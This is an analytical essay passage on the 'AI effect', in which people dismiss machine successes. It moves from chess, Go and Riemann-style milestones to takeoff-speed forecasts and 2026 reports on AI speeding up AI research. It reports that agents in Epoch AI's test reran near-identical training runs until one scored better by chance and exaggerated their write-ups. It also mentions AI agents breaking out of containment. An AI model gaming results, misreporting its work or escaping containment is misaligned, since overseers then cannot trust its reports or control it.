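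A decade of progress in computer chess had changed Hofstadter's mind by February 1996, when Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the *New York Times*, in a report that also appeared in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

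Davis's description of Deep Blue supports him. The program found extraordinarily good moves, but it couldn't define checkmate or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Hofstadter then said that music and literature, unlike chess, required a soul. His later reactions look to me much more like learning than like protecting a conclusion. When a program called EMI imitated Chopin well enough to fool many of the teachers at a leading music school, he said the program terrified him, and he didn't call music trivial. In 2014 he told engineers at Google that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and by 2023 language models had convinced him that the human mind was less complex than he had believed.

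He also objects, in a magazine profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, that Deep Blue's success doesn't show how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a good reason for a cognitive scientist to lose interest in Deep Blue, but it has little bearing on how fast AI was improving.

### Other reactions to Deep Blue and Watson

Some people thought Deep Blue showed more intelligence than they had expected. Kasparov wrote in his Time essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he first glimpsed artificial intelligence when the machine gave up a pawn with no forced way to win it back. Herbert Simon said Deep Blue was thinking, because it could discard useless moves without examining them all.

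The philosopher John Searle disagreed, calling chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He thought the computer's victory mattered no more than a pocket calculator being better than people at arithmetic. After Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch, George Johnson wrote in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer* that the result was as easy to explain away as losing a race to a train, but on reflection he found it eerie that a computer made of neurons had lost to one made of microchips.

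In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings at *Jeopardy!*. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reports that Jennings conceded by writing on his screen that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". Searle replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson didn't know it had won. Warthen, in *Just FYI*, quotes his argument at length:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English.
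2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's.
3. He still doesn't understand any Chinese.
4. A computer running a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

Searle published this argument in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, so he didn't invent a new standard to exclude Watson. But no performance could meet his standard, because the man in the Chinese room already answers perfectly. Even if Searle is right, a machine without understanding might do every job that people do, so his verdict on Watson can't help us estimate the pace of AI progress.

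### Bias or learning?

Bias or learning can explain most of these dismissals. People may be moving the standard to protect a conclusion they already hold, or they may have learned from the success that the task never needed general intelligence.

McCorduck later favoured a version of the bias explanation. She wrote that the real issue was the social definition of thinking, not the scientific one, and that it had mattered most to a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence. Mind Matters (2025), a site hostile to the idea of machine minds, defends the learning explanation. Like Chollet, it argues that Kasparov had to use general intelligence to become good at chess, while IBM's engineers could build a machine that played well without it. That seems right about Deep Blue, but the site then infers a radical difference between minds and machines in general,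 which one chess computer can't establish.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much we should learn from a success. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a task needs general ability. If it does, a narrow system has a 5% chance of appearing to master it this decade, perhaps through a workaround nobody foresaw. If it doesn't, the chance is 50%. After a narrow system succeeds, the probability that the task needs general ability is

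(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.275 ≈ 9%

A decade without success would instead have raised it from 50% to 66%. So it was reasonable for Hofstadter to hold his view while chess programs were weak and to give it up later. Changing one's mind about a task after a machine masters it isn't by itself a sign of bias.

The calculation only works if the successful system is narrow. Suppose the system can also write software, translate and answer legal questions, and had a 30% chance of success if the task needs general ability and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Its success then lowers the probability that the task needs general ability only from 50% to about 38%. We knew that Deep Blue was narrow because it could do nothing but play chess. A critic who calls a language model narrow needs similar evidence. It would be circular to conclude that the task was easy because the model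 succeeded, and then that the model is narrow because the task was easy.

### When a dismissal is inconsistent

When a machine masters a task that critics had chosen as a test of intelligence, they often revise their view of the task but not of the judgement that led them to choose it. In 1996, a reporter asked the technology forecaster Paul Saffo about Deep Blue, and Saffo wondered what the "new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested playing Go, or filling in a tax return without triggering an audit. AlphaGo met the first of these measures twenty years later, and like Deep Blue it could play only one game.

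Suppose people list many tasks that they think need general ability. Their judgement is either good, so that 90% of the listed tasks really need it, or poor, so that only 10% do. If both are equally likely, each task initially has a 50% chance of needing general ability, as in the earlier example. Each time a narrow system succeeds at a listed task, that is evidence that their judgement is poor.

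| Named tasks that narrow systems have mastered | Chance that the next named task needs general ability |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 24% |
| Two | 13% |

Someone who dismisses chess and then Go as tests of intelligence, but stays just as confident about the next task, is treating each mistake as unrelated to the others. They can avoid this inconsistency by explaining why the old judgement failed and why that reason doesn't apply to the new task. For example, a critic might say that chess has fixed rules and an automatic score, while running a business has neither. But chess had these features in 1979 too, so the explanation is more convincing from someone who gave it before the machine won.

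People who dismiss AI's successes rarely conclude that, if one task after another turns out not to need general intelligence, narrow systems can probably take over many of the remaining tasks too. To be consistent, they should expect AI's average capability to rise sooner, even if no machine ever has an ability shared across tasks, like the one psychologists look for in people.

### Would the sceptics of 2006 have been convinced?

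In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses many people of this kind of inconsistency. He wrote it in September, a week after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. He says that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs to expect before AI could take over the world, including AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the Clay Institute's prize problems. Both have now happened, and he rejects the "neverending shell game" in which people deny ever doubting a result and name a new one that would change their minds.

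His own test is to imagine sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years. He is sure his younger self would have taken it for the start of an AI Singularity, a period of runaway change caused by AI, and he holds himself to that answer.

The test stops people from moving their standards, but it also stops them from correcting standards that were wrong. If someone had sent the news of Deep Blue's victory back to 1979, Hofstadter would have concluded that machines with general intelligence existed, and he would have been wrong. People in the past didn't know which shortcuts researchers would find. Aaronson also wrote his reconstruction of the sceptics' position in 2026, when it was easy to remember the signs that had come true and forget the rest.

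His case is still much stronger than the imaginary one about chess, because the advances reported in 2026 cover several very different abilities and many of them came from general-purpose models. He also accepts that progress is uneven, and mentions that he still unloads the dishwasher himself.

Häggström gives an example of a moving standard in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026). Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks real creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Asking great questions may well be a separate skill that AI lacks, but almost all humans would fail this test too, so it is a poor measure of human-level ability.

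### Does a proof have to give people understanding?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to understand a proof and share it with one another. They consider proofs special because readers can, in principle, check them instead of trusting someone else, which is impossible when only a machine can follow the proof.

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). This older, formal definition doesn't mention readers. A proof checked in Lean meets this kind of standard.

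De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many mathematicians treat formal proof as the ideal, and suggest that the large number of AI-generated proofs may lead them to a new ideal that emphasises understanding. Although the timing is suspicious, because machines had just met the old ideal, the wish for understanding is much older than these models. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the first proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976 because it relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases.

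I find their argument convincing as an account of what mathematicians want, but not as a reason to discount AI's progress. Aaronson thought probably nobody had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166-page Navier-Stokes solution, but whether anyone understands it later doesn't change how hard it was to find. Explaining mathematics is better scored as a separate ability.

### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

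In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They argue that people resist this conclusion partly because they judge machines by unfair, human-centred standards.

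They don't rely on one decisive test. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises their three levels of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Met by February 2026, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
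| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required |

They don't require the superhuman level, since few people reach it. The following autumn's proofs arguably reached that level in mathematics, by a standard written months earlier.

Critics rejected the conclusion for different reasons. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the argument, and points out that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as if they were the same. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature*, and a longer version of their reply appears in Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Marcus says such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. He adds that flexibility has always been central to the idea of general AI. The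 abstract of *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* extends the objection to correct solutions of open mathematical problems.

Marcus was already asking in 2018 how far success in Go would carry over to other tasks, so it would be unfair to say he invented this standard for the occasion. He also had good evidence in February, since AI agents had recently failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index. They did far better by November, so anyone who repeats the objection now should say what score would lead them to drop it.

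Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of general capability, and either side could reach its conclusion without bias. Chen and colleagues consider a system generally capable if it is good at many things despite some gaps, as people are. Marcus cares more about how a system handles unfamiliar situations, so he gives more weight to a single serious weakness.

### How the AI effect distorts estimates of pace

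Suppose AI masters five tasks a year from a list of 100. An observer who keeps the list sees the score rise from 5 to 10 to 15. Another observer replaces every mastered task with a harder one and sees a score of zero every year. If that observer returns to the original list after 15 years, the score seems to leap from 0 to 75. The AI effect can therefore hide steady progress for a long time and then make it look sudden.

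Test designers also replace tests, with good reason, once models all get full marks on them. Epoch AI's index puts old and new tests on one scale, so replacing a test doesn't hide progress.

Never dismissing a success leads to overestimating progress. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. By that standard, general AI would have arrived with Deep Blue in 1997, and anyone who extrapolated from that date would have committed the first-step fallacy.

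Dismissing a domain can also change the reference class, making AI progress look either slower or faster. Leaving out easy tasks like arithmetic makes it look slower, which may have happened in Grace's sample. Excluding chess as mere calculation makes it look faster, because AI crossed the range of human skill in chess very slowly.

### Do criteria fixed in advance solve the problem?

Naming a criterion in advance, as people did with the Riemann hypothesis, makes it harder to change the standard unnoticed. It is better to record a forecast than to rely on memory, as Häggström did in a September 2025 video when he bet that AI, not a human, would resolve the hypothesis.

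But a criterion fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Hofstadter published his view of chess 18 years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, but that only ensured people could see he had been wrong.

Publishing a test also gives developers a target. IBM built Deep Blue for chess and Watson for *Jeopardy!*, and David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, says in Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* that his goal was "to simply solve a task". A company that prepares for a famous test can pass it without making its machine better at anything else. Test designers can reduce this problem by announcing the kind of task in advance and keeping the actual tasks secret.

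Requiring one system to pass several very different tests helps more. Suppose a general system would pass any given test 90% of the time, and a narrower one, with luck and special preparation, 30% of the time. One pass favours generality by 3 to 1, and five passes by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, if the tests are independent. But five tests that all have fixed rules and an automatic score would provide little more evidence than one.

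## What do narrow crossings say about takeoff?

Even a test of human-level ability that everyone accepted would not show how fast AI would improve after passing it. Past crossings, such as the one in chess, are a poor guide because it was still people who improved the programs. If AI took over AI research, its ability in that one domain would affect the pace of progress in all the others.

The order of the crossings could then matter more than their length. Suppose people would need another 20 years to bring AI past the best humans in every domain. If AI passes the best humans at AI research after 2 years and then makes all other progress ten times as fast, the remaining 18 years of work take 1.8 years, for a total of 3.8. If AI research is the last domain to cross, the whole process takes 20 years. The 49 years AI took in chess are compatible with either outcome.

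### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one requires 100%. At today's rate of roughly 3%, doubling takes more than 20 years, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by modern standards. The practical difference between a slow and a fast takeoff is whether people would live through several years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme changes.

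In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, in this sense, at about 30%. He had intended the gap between four years and one to exceed any historical precedent, but AI Impacts found two possible precedents in rough estimates of output around the beginnings of farming.

Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks leaps like the one in Go happen mainly in neglected fields. When many people work on a valuable technology, he argues, someone usually builds a slightly worse version first, and that version is already useful.

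Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from narrow cases: a small technical improvement can have a large effect once it passes some threshold. He and Christiano discussed several cases in 2021, including AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods, while the first AlphaFold wasn't. He also says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world.

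AlphaFold 2 is good evidence of such a threshold in one task, but it doesn't show that many tasks have thresholds at the same point, which a sudden rise in general capability would require. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is about general ability, but Hanson's explanation, that culture accounts for much of the difference, is still a serious alternative.

Yudkowsky also rejects world output as a measure. He expects it to stay on trend until AI suddenly ends the world, because regulation and slow institutions would keep earlier systems from transforming the economy. For example, he argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would barely speed up its delivery. This is a strong objection to measuring AI's ability by Christiano's test, since in 2026 AI surpassed the best mathematicians without anything like a 19% rise in world output.

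Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about self-improvement. Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees but thinks the gap might be only a month or an hour. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

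So far, Christiano has been closer to right about how long the mediocre stage would last, since by late 2026 AI had been a useful but limited research assistant for many months. But even if AI takes a long time to reach a threshold, passing it could still bring a sudden change.

### From coding to superintelligence in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of a takeoff driven by AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at coding and then reaches superintelligence within a year.

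| Milestone | What the AI does | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of research | Work to the next milestone, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Codes 30 times as fast as the best engineer, in many copies | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best researcher at all AI research, but much faster | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far surpasses the best researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
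| Superintelligence | Far surpasses the best people at every mental task | Around the end of 2027 | 2,000 times | |

The dates follow fairly closely from the last two columns. Suppose a step would take people H years, and the speed-up rises from a to b along the way, growing by the same percentage with each unit of progress. The step then takes

H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The first step takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.4 years. The three steps take roughly 5, 4 and 2 months, so AI does 118 years of human research in under a year.

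Only the first milestone depends much on measurements. The forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons and the scores of AI agents on research engineering tasks, then allowed for the difference between tests and real work. The other speed-ups and the years of human work are their own estimates.

Two of the later steps depend on inferring general ability from narrow ability. To become a superhuman researcher, a superhuman coder has to learn to judge which experiments are worth running, and that judgement is much harder to score than coding. The final step assumes that an AI that is superb at AI research can soon produce one that is superb at everything else. Better learning methods would help in most domains, but some domains also need data that only slow experiments or years of real use can provide.

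*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examined the forecast date of the first milestone. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, any number of doublings fit into 5 years, so the forecast hardly depends on the length of tasks AI can do today. The forecasters accepted several criticisms.

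Their successor, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, put the full automation of coding years later, mainly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. It also separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, once AI has automated coding, the pace of progress depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

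In the new model, an AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and a typical professional. Narrow crossings could therefore help to estimate how much research it takes to get from the level of the best humans to superintelligence, but the estimates differ widely by domain. In chess, twice the gap between a typical professional and Carlsen is 1,364 rating points, which would take about 32 years at the average pace of chess programs as they crossed the human range. In mathematics, AI went from a silver medal at the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than two years. Nobody has measured how fast AI crosses the human range in research taste.

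### What AI companies report about their own research

By late 2026, forecasters had direct evidence about AI research and no longer had to rely on analogies with other domains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. Their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

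Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, so the odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring. On the two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds rose 2.9-fold in seven months. At that pace, closing an 11-fold gap would take about 16 months, which is short by historical standards but longer than AI 2027 allows for the whole rise from superhuman coder to superintelligence.

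The least automated work may not appear in these figures. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what researchers used agents for. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for each day of human work. Their use has grown very quickly since, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures it by what it would cost at public prices. But neither figure measures progress, because an agent can work for days on an unnecessary experiment.

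*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether agents can invent something useful. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to find a better way to train a model. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper neither agent had seen. That method lets a model learn from the details of its mistakes, such as error messages, as well as from its final score.

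Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after adjusting for the slower training it caused. In the full report, Owen (2026) gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the human method still couldn't match it, so carrying out a good idea was difficult for them too.

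Epoch AI tested agents on only one invention, and companies have stronger models than the ones it used. The agents also worked alone, whereas people can use AI for the parts of research it does well and do the rest themselves. AI could therefore speed up a laboratory's work long before it can replace the researchers.

AI seems to have sped up AI development at Anthropic. Researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on a version of Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

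Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work. Outsiders can't check the argument properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Can the acceleration continue?

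Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI adds only labour, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four- to ninefold.
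3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. However, METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find such effects hard to judge.

A model by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, which some of his colleagues disagree with, suggests that a tenfold speed-up would be hard to achieve through coding alone. If researchers spend half their time on other work and faster coding can't replace any of it, even instant coding would only double their output. So either AI already speeds up much of this other work too, or at least one of Cotra's assumptions is wrong.

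Cotra expects each improvement in AI to speed up the next, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the reported acceleration several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the improving.)

But we can't tell from one year of faster progress whether progress will then speed up or slow down. Suppose the next doubling of some measure of AI's ability takes 12 months. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20% less time than the one before, and about 26 years if each took 20% more.

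In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts that AI could improve rapidly for a while, but disputes that growth will keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people. He thinks supporters of that claim rely on evidence from single moments. Several of his objections apply directly to automated AI research.

Good ideas become harder to find, which could slow takeoff. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent far more on research as its productivity fell 18-fold. AI could add research labour much faster than chip companies could hire people. But the extra researchers would still need experiments, which use chips and electricity that take years to provide.

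Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, much as weak links limit an economy. AI 2027's 25-fold speed-up is possible only if no more than 4% of research work stays at its old pace. For its 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups, the limits are 0.4% and 0.05%. The forecasters did allow for bottlenecks, since they expected enormously faster coding to speed up research only fivefold. Their later speed-ups depend on AI removing nearly all the remaining bottlenecks, for example by choosing experiments so well that it needs far fewer. If the speed-up stopped at tenfold, the 118 years of research would take at least 12 years.

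His argument from chess and Go is less convincing. He cites the finding that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear growth in ratings, and infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing power. But ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of about 242 points, which multiplies those odds by four. The odds therefore grew exponentially too, but more slowly than computing power. METR's time horizons have also doubled repeatedly, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure.

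### If AI research has a jagged profile too

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should measure how uneven their models' abilities are. This matters especially in AI research, because a company's overall progress can depend on the tasks its models do worst.

Suppose coding, running experiments and similar tasks take 60% of researchers' time, and choosing what to try takes 40%. If AI makes the first group of tasks instant but doesn't help with choosing what to try, research becomes 2.5 times as fast. If AI later makes that choice ten times as fast too, research becomes 25 times as fast. Most of the acceleration then comes from the last skill to improve, even though AI's average score across research tasks may already have been high for years.

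Rapid progress at coding is good evidence for a moderate speed-up, with people doing the tasks AI can't, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this. It is weak evidence for AI 2027's later multipliers, which depend on tasks like those in Epoch AI's test. The 2026 results on that test are poor, but AI improved so quickly on OpenAI's research tasks that a low score today doesn't imply a delay of decades. Repeating Epoch AI's test with inventions that new models haven't seen would provide better evidence about takeoff than another record in coding.

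The step from AI research to all other work has the same weakness. A company that completely automated its research could improve its models' mathematics within weeks, but it would still wait a year for the results of a year-long clinical trial. AI could then improve explosively at most work on a computer and much more slowly at work that depends on physical trials, as weak-links models of the economy would suggest. Such a takeoff could still count as slow under Christiano's test, because world output depends on both kinds of work.
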